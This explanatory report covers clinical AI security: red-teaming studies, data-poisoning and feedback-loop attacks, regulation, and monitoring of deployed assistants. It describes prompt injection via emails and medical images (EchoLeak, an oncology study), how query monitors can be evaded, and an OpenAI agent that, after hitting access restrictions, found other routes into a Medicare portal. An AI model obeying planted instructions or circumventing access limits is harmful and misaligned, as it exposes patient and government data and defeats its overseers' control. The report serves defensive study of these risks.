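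Feier and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language software. They used GPT-5 to score the answers, including GPT-5's own, and people reviewed about 10% of them. The reviewers found that GPT-5 had missed cases where a model changed its recommendation for no medical reason after a demographic detail was changed. They also found that sympathetic wording could hide a missing safety step. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, so a hospital should look at a model's worst answers as well as its average.

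### Slow attacks on linked programs

Red teaming usually tests one model at a time, but in practice one program may write up a visit, another may assign billing codes to the notes, and later programs may rely on both. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) reports a simulation of five linked administrative programs in a primary care practice, with 1,000 artificial patients. The researchers ran eight kinds of attack 100 times each. In some attacks, errors from one cycle fed into the next.

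| Scenario | Total error |
|---|---|
| Accidental drift | 0.31 |
| One change of 10%, without feedback | 0.39 |
| Changes of 1% over 100 feedback cycles | 2.94 |

The researchers describe the single large change as indistinguishable from noise in practice. The small repeated changes caused more than nine times as much error as accidental drift, and only this scenario passed the threshold they had set for clinical relevance. Attacking the documentation and coding programs together caused 1.55 times as much error as attacking one program.

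These results show that feedback can make a small change dangerous, but they don't show that small changes are worse than large ones, because the two attacks in the table differ in both size and feedback. A 10% change fed back 100 times might have done more damage. The results also depend on how the researchers programmed errors to pass from one stage to the next, and errors may spread differently in a real practice.

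The researchers also asked whether monitoring could distinguish an attack from accidental drift. They mainly report error sizes rather than detection or false-alarm rates, so the question remains open. If an error grows by 1% per cycle, it will be about 10% larger after ten cycles and 170% larger after 100. A monitor that compares each cycle with the previous one will only ever measure a 1% change, whereas one that compares each cycle with a fixed starting point will eventually detect the growth. Neither monitor can distinguish an attack from a faulty update without provenance records.

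In another scenario, the team poisoned training data with examples from a public set of triage cases. The simulated system then rated 11.7% of patients as less urgent than they were. A hospital using this figure would also need the rate for an unpoisoned model, since ordinary triage software makes such mistakes too.

### AI agents as auditors

Many hospitals have no one who can run these tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* reports a June 2026 experiment on whether AI agents could do it instead. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for four tests. It had to write the code, run the tests, combine the results and produce a report, using at most 40 commands.

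Each of three AI agents audited six models three times, for a total of 54 runs. Three of the models predicted whether a breast tumour was malignant, and the other three predicted deaths in intensive care.

| AI agent | Fully correct runs | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

In five of its seven failed runs, GPT-4o stopped without submitting a report. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it calculated the four results correctly but combined them wrongly, giving a model 34.84 points instead of 56.84. Newer models have replaced all three agents, so the success rates are out of date, but the run times still show how quick such an audit can be. Claude audited all six models in about 25 minutes.

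The agents did not have to work out how to attack anything, because the instructions described each test step by step. The experiment therefore measured whether they could carry out an audit, not whether they could design one. The audit itself was also narrow. It combined four results, each between 0 and 1, into a score out of 100:

$$100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{input}}+0.25\,s_{\text{member}}+0.20\,s_{\text{calibration}}+0.20\,s_{\text{boundary}}).$$

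The first result measures how well the model withstands small changes to its input, and the second how well it resists membership inference. Calibration measures whether, for example, about 70% of patients with a predicted 70% risk of death actually die. The last result measures how far a patient's data must move towards that of a patient with the opposite outcome before the prediction changes. The score does not cover model inversion, data exfiltration or bias between patient groups, although SACRO-ML, the package for secure research environments, does test attribute inference.

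Even for membership inference, the score can miss a serious problem. A model that let an attacker identify every training patient would lose only 25 points, so it could still score 75, which counts as conditionally acceptable. The score also uses the attack's average accuracy, so a few highly exposed patients, like those Knolle and colleagues found, would barely change it.

A high score for resisting altered inputs can also be misleading. For models that combine many decision trees, the test uses a simpler stand-in model to choose how to alter the inputs. Two of the audited models got perfect scores, but the experiment can't show whether they resisted the attack or the attack was poorly targeted because of the stand-in.

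### Whether simulations predict real attacks

The red-teaming studies mostly simulate a user who types prompts. None simulates a researcher who exports a model file, a cloud provider who reads patient data, or an employee who edits training labels. The primary care simulation includes a compromised supplier, but no real person tried to get past a hospital's defences. These omissions matter because practitioners rated cloud providers and colleagues as far more capable attackers than patients.

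Most scenarios also leave out financial gain, although it is the best-documented motive for cheating in healthcare. Chang and colleagues cite a US fraud case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses. The case shows that people with legitimate access to patient records sometimes misuse it for profit, though not that anyone attacked a clinical model. A more realistic test might check whether a clinic could change its records to make a model approve more expensive treatment.

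The results depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. Clinicians tend to test for bad advice, and security researchers for attacks they know how to carry out. Patients, who would suffer the harm, rarely take part. Pan and colleagues' adaptive agents and Feier and colleagues' fixed scenarios made similar models look very different, and a vendor could choose whichever design favored its product. Hospitals could reduce this problem by having someone other than the vendor choose the attackers and agree in advance on what counts as failure.

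None of these studies reports comparing its predictions with a later attack on a clinical model. The FDA's approach suggests that this may not matter much, since a test that finds an easily exploited weakness gives a good reason to fix it, even if nobody exploits it. But such a test doesn't help a hospital decide whether to spend money on poisoning tests or better passwords, because that depends on what attackers actually do.

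A lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 100 hospitals used a model for a year and none was attacked, the true rate could still be as high as three attacks per 100 hospitals a year, at 95% confidence. It could be even higher if hospitals failed to notice some attacks. A hospital could help test the predictions in each threat model by dating it, keeping it unchanged and checking whether later incidents followed an attack path it lists. Records of hospital breaches already exist, but they would have to include whether a model was involved.

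### What US regulators require

The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance is final but mostly not binding. It recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model covering the whole system around a device, including suppliers, updates and the device's removal from use. The binding requirements come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have a plan for handling weaknesses found after release, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of software components.

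The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific about AI, but it is a draft marked "not for implementation". It lists data poisoning, model inversion, data leakage and deliberately introduced bias among the risks that manufacturers should consider. At a minimum, the FDA would want penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and tests of how the software handles malformed input. Neither would normally reveal that a model had memorised patients' data or that someone had changed the labels for one group.

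Other parts of the draft would do more to expose bias. The FDA asks for results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. An employee who poisoned one hospital's records would then find it harder to alter the test records as well. But the groups don't have to be large enough for a reliable comparison unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them.

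The draft also suggests differential privacy as a defence against forged data that introduces bias. This could instead increase bias, since the noise it adds can reduce accuracy most for small groups, though the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the effect on accuracy.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version of the guidance on its "B-list", which is for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit". The fiscal year ended in September, and on October 22 the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft. The draft already seems to affect reviews, though. Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's questions about AI security, including poisoning and access to personal data, even for some products that don't connect to the internet.

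Generative models may eventually get their own rules. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about them (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The discussion paper proposes rating devices on two risk scales and testing their competence (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It invites comments and imposes no requirements.

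Many AI systems used in hospitals fall outside all of this. The FDA regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Purely administrative software generally isn't regulated this way, although the survey respondents named administrative work as one of AI's main uses.

The HIPAA Security Rule applies more widely because it covers electronic patient information in any software a hospital uses. It requires hospitals and their contractors to analyse the risks to that information and protect it with administrative, physical and technical safeguards. Dhiman points out that HIPAA predates modern machine learning and doesn't directly address model training. Hospitals therefore have to work out for themselves that prompt logs, search indexes built from clinical notes and the model itself may contain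 patient information.

HIPAA's privacy rules also don't cover de-identified records. Records count as de-identified if a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA therefore wouldn't require a hospital that trains a model on such records to test it for membership inference, even though the attack doesn't need names in the training data.

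### What EU law requires

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The chances of extracting that data from the model and of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must both be insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR continues to apply to it.

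The Board expects regulators to decide case by case and look at the developer's evidence, including tests against membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data. It does not set a numerical limit or require a particular test. A hospital might struggle to rely on a good average score if an audit had also found a few patients whom an attacker could identify almost every time.

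Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This kind of feedback caused the largest errors in the primary care simulation.

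The Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. As adopted in 2024, it applied these requirements to triage systems from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended text for their dates. Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to simulate or what result counts as a pass.

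## Watching deployed systems for data theft (from 2025)

Tests before release mostly measure what a model retained from its training data. Many assistants now also read live patient records, run other programs and send messages, so they can leak patient data even if the model has memorised nothing and nobody has tampered with its training data. Hospitals therefore also have to monitor these systems in use.

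### Assistants that read live records

A language model answers a question using its parameters and the text supplied with the question. An assistant adds software that fetches this text and acts on the answer. When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's treatment, the assistant searches the record system, copies the relevant notes into the model's input and returns a summary. If it also has an email tool, it can send the summary to another clinic.

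An assistant can copy a patient's whole current record, whereas extracting memorised text yields passages from old notes. Differential privacy doesn't protect these records, because they were never in the training data. The risk depends on which records the assistant can open and where it can send them.

Patients are also connecting their own records to AI assistants. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT Health broadly available in the United States in July 2026 and that users can link it to their medical records. In November, OpenAI announced that it was extending the service to its personal agents, including health updates that users don't have to request. An agent that acts without a request may handle medical data when nobody is monitoring it.

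### Instructions planted in a document

The model receives the doctor's request and the retrieved notes together as text, and it can't reliably distinguish commands from the rest. If a referral letter contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the doctor had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker only needs a way to get a document into the record, which many patients, outside clinics and suppliers have without a hospital account.

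The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads a company's emails and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

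Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness on medical images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They ran 594 attacks on four models that read both images and text, and all four were susceptible. Some instructions were embedded in the images and hard for a person to see. The attacks aimed to make the models give harmful answers, such as overlooking a tumour, not to steal data. EchoLeak shows that planted instructions can leak private data, and the oncology study shows that they can work through a medical image, but neither involved theft from a hospital's assistant.

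### What happened in 2026

The AI-related disclosures hospitals reported in 2026 were simpler. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, an employee uploaded a spreadsheet of patient information to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. No account of the incident describes an attack. The hospital notified 3,182 patients, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September, and may have included names, record numbers and medications, but no Social Security numbers.

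The hospital discovered the upload during an internal review, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily (2026) dates the discovery to September 21. Since the spreadsheet included September patients, the hospital must have found it within about three weeks of the upload. The hospital had the employee delete the file and the conversation, and asked the company behind the tool to delete its copy. Hospitals can't easily check whether a company has complied.

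Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed a similar misuse of data on November 5. People it did not name had put patients' radiology information into AI tools for research, without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the data included diagnoses, treatment plans, record numbers and scan identification numbers, but not patients' names or contact details. Weill Cornell found no evidence that outsiders had obtained the data. It learned of the misuse on September 6 but has not explained how it found out.

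A third case looks like a mistake. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, announced that a file with limited patient information had been "inadvertently uploaded" to an outside AI platform on May 25, during a study that its ethics board had approved. Ethics approval therefore doesn't ensure that researchers will use the right tools.

As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find Australian health spending statistics. When the agent ran into access restrictions, it looked for other ways in and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody is known to have intended the intrusion. Robinson (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* that the agent opened public and non-public files across several government systems and reportedly wrote files to an internal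 server. The portal held aggregate data on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI itself discovered the access in August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the government agency that runs Medicare on September 10. Robinson dates the access to June 18 and AsiaOne to July 18. The June date better fits Robinson's statement that almost three months passed before OpenAI notified the agency. Information Age reports in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that officials' emails and texts show further delays in Canberra.

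The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, had published advice on the risks of AI agents on July 24. The advice used the example of another OpenAI test, in which models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the June date is right, an agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks before the advice was published, and OpenAI had not yet noticed.

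None of these four incidents involved model inversion, membership inference or planted instructions. But they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are, because a hospital can report only what it notices, and a spreadsheet in an employee's chat history is much easier to find than an unusual series of queries.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Some attacks leave a pattern in the queries. The warfarin attack, for example, could take three queries about the same patient, one for each genotype. A monitor can therefore look for records that differ in only one field. Doctors also produce this pattern, for instance when they check how a patient's risk would change if the patient stopped smoking, so the monitor will sometimes flag ordinary care.

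Copying a model takes many more queries than looking for one person's data, because the attacker needs answers from across the whole range of possible patients. The queries may come faster than any clinic could send them, or include far more rare combinations of patient characteristics than a clinic would see. Attacks that rebuild an image by adjusting it step by step also need long runs of similar queries. Monitoring works better against both kinds of attack than against a few careful queries about one person.

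Rate limits also work better against model copying than against attacks on individual patients. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would need nearly three years to copy a model that takes 100,000 queries. The same account could still use the three-query attack on 33 patients a day, or about 12,000 a year, and an attacker interested in a single patient would never reach the limit.

### Why one ordinary query escapes

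A membership test may need only one query about the targeted patient, and that query looks like any radiologist's. The attacker runs the rest of the test on their own computer. RMIA, the less computationally demanding attack in the *Nature* audit, also needs the model's scores for other radiographs, but the attacker can collect these slowly and reuse them for every patient.

Better monitoring software can't distinguish membership tests from ordinary queries if the two look exactly alike, because any rule based on a query's content will flag both at the same rate. A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary queries will catch 1% of the membership tests, which is no better than picking queries at random.

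The hospital can still use information from outside the query. If it runs the model itself, it can require each query to come from the record of a patient under the user's care. An employee who tested a neighbour's old scan would then fail the check or leave evidence in the access log. A vendor that receives scans from hundreds of hospitals usually can't tell whether a user has a good reason to ask about a patient. The vendor could show less precise scores, but this only makes some attacks harder.

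### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate monitor struggles when attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries a day, of which 10 are malicious. The monitor catches 99% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It will raise 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99\times10}{0.99\times10+0.01\times99{,}990}\approx 1\%.$$

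At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time staff. They would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false and might start dismissing the real ones. The false-positive rate has to fall a long way before the alarms become useful:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
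| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The table is generous, because a stricter monitor would normally miss more attacks as well.

Judging accounts instead of single queries can help a lot. Suppose the 100,000 queries come from 2,000 users who send 50 each, and all 10 malicious queries come from one of them. The hospital investigates an account only if the monitor flags at least five of its queries in a day. If false flags occur independently, an ordinary user will reach five flags on about one day in 7,000. The hospital would get a false alarm every three or four days and would almost certainly catch the attacker.

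False flags are not really independent, though, because a specialist in rare diseases sends unusual queries all day and might set off the alarm every week. The hospital could compare each user with colleagues in the same department, but this takes time to set up, and a small department may have nobody to compare with. An attacker who spreads the 10 queries over 10 accounts would usually avoid the alarm.

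### Access logs and unusual use

Hospitals already log who opens which patient's record, and they can check these logs for unusual behaviour, such as a billing clerk opening 400 records overnight. AI assistants make the logs harder to interpret. One question from a doctor may lead an assistant to open 40 notes, so a large number of reads no longer suggests theft. If every assistant connects through one shared account, the log won't show which doctor asked.

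To be useful, an assistant's log has to record who made each request, what they asked, each document the assistant retrieved and each tool it used. Staff can then trace an unexpected email back to the document that prompted it. The log will contain patient data, including the questions doctors typed, so the hospital has to protect it like any other record.

In *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam argues for monitoring what agents do as well as what people tell them to do. Exabeam sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the Medicare incident supports it. The agent's task was harmless, so only a record of its actions could show that it had gone where it shouldn't have.

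### Filters on outgoing data

An outbound filter inspects data before it leaves a hospital's network or computers and blocks anything that looks like patient information. USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, tells staff that it blocks apparent patient information from being uploaded to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from its own machines. Because the filter covers only those machines, it can't stop someone from photographing a screen with a personal phone. A filter that covers only a list of well-known tools also has to be updated as new ones appear.

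Such filters would probably catch some of the data in the 2026 disclosures more easily than the rest. The Johns Hopkins spreadsheet had thousands of rows with dates, record numbers and apparently names, which software can recognise easily. The Weill Cornell data had no names, so a filter would have had to recognise record and scan numbers, or tell that a passage described a real patient. Strict rules for such passages would also block teaching cases and template text. Even the detectors researchers use to check model outputs for identifiers miss some.

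An attacker who controls an assistant through planted instructions can also have it rephrase or encode the data so that a filter doesn't recognise it. Restricting the assistant to a short list of approved addresses is more dependable, because the filter can block messages to any other address whatever they contain. The list won't help if the attacker can read messages at one of the approved addresses.

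### Decoy records

A decoy record describes an invented patient whom no one has a reason to look up. Anyone who opens it is either making a mistake or searching where they shouldn't, so decoys produce very few false alarms and largely avoid the base-rate problem. They resemble the canaries that developers plant in training data, except that canaries are used to test whether a model has memorised a record.

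Decoy records work best against large thefts. The table shows the chance that a thief who takes records at random from a database of 500,000 will take at least one decoy.

| Records taken | With 50 decoys | With 500 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,182 | 27% | 96% |

Someone who wants one patient's record will almost never open a decoy record. An employee exporting a list of real admissions, as at Johns Hopkins, might not either, unless the hospital had also invented admissions for its decoys. More realistic decoys can distort hospital statistics or end up in the training data for the next model. The hospital needs a private list of decoys so it can remove them from reports and prevent staff from reserving beds for them.

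### Limiting what an assistant can do

An attacker can steal data through planted instructions only if the assistant can read private records, take in text from outsiders and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft and, unlike monitoring, doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

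For an assistant that drafts discharge letters, the easiest capability to remove is sending. A doctor can check the text and address of each letter and then send it. The hospital can also restrict the assistant to the record of the patient whose letter the doctor has opened. A planted instruction to collect other patients' diagnoses would then fail, and the attacker could expose at most that one patient's data.

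An assistant limited to one patient's records can't find everyone who missed a follow-up scan, and a doctor who has to approve 60 letters a day may stop reading them closely. The hospital could give the search to a separate assistant that can read many patients' records but can't read outside documents or send anything.

The record system has to enforce the limits, because the model may not follow a written instruction. In the Medicare incident, the agent kept looking for other routes after it met a restriction, and Robinson quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that it "didn't accept no for an answer". A limit offers little protection against this behaviour if it relies on the agent to comply or covers only the most obvious route to the data.

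### Whether ordinary security monitoring is enough

Many hospitals can't afford a separate security programme for AI, and Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (August 2026) argue in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* that hospitals don't need one for the most urgent threats. The researchers identify 42 techniques that hospitals should prioritise detecting, including using stolen logins, sending malicious email attachments and exploiting weaknesses in public websites. They claim that the same detections also cover attacks on clinical AI. A thief with a doctor's login can open a patient database or query a model, so noticing the stolen login protects both.

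Despite its title, the analysis covers eight years, from 2017 to 2024, and does not count breaches. The team started with 44 attackers known to have targeted healthcare: 25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns. For each attacker, the team collected every technique listed in MITRE's public catalogue of conventional attacks, which gave 1,214 records of 333 techniques. Some of these records may describe attacks on targets outside healthcare, such as banks or governments. A technique usually made the top 42 if at least ten of the attackers used it, or if at least six did and the catalogue offered few ways to detect it. Techniques linked to vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs had exploited also qualified.

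The link to clinical AI is less well supported than the ranking. Rahi and colleagues list 23 of the 42 techniques in detail. MITRE connects only six of these to attacks on AI systems, and the researchers say they inferred the other 17 connections from similarities in the attackers' aims. They have not yet tested their framework on live hospital data, and ready-made detection rules exist for only 12 of the 42 techniques.

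Still, conventional intrusions do far more known damage. The analysis cites the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payment processor. That attack cost $2.4 billion and affected 192.7 million people, about 60,000 times as many as Johns Hopkins notified. A hospital that can't detect a stolen login therefore has little reason to start with software that detects model inversion.

The argument for monitoring models as well is that some attacks don't require a break-in. The analysis mostly covers techniques intruders use to prepare, get in, look around and take data. It doesn't discuss membership inference or model inversion, and a customer who runs a membership test uses a valid account for its normal purpose. The staff at Johns Hopkins and Weill Cornell weren't intruders either, and detecting what they did required controls on where data could go or someone reviewing how staff used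 AI tools. Rahi and colleagues themselves say that controls on the integrity of models and the data that feeds them remain important.

Monitoring the model's queries would not have caught those uploads, and it can't reliably catch a membership test. It is most useful for assistants. Suppose a planted instruction in a referral letter makes an assistant open 300 unrelated records. The database log would show an approved program reading records, as it does all day. Only a log of the assistant's own steps would show that the reads began after it opened the letter and had nothing to do with the doctor's question. The hospital can send this log to its existing security system, where the same staff can review it.

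Hospitals also need to keep the logs long enough to cover a whole intrusion. In the five longer campaigns for which Rahi and colleagues had dates, attackers stayed active for an average of 517 days. A hospital that deleted its assistant's logs after 90 days might discover such an intrusion but be unable to tell which patients' records the attacker had taken at the start.
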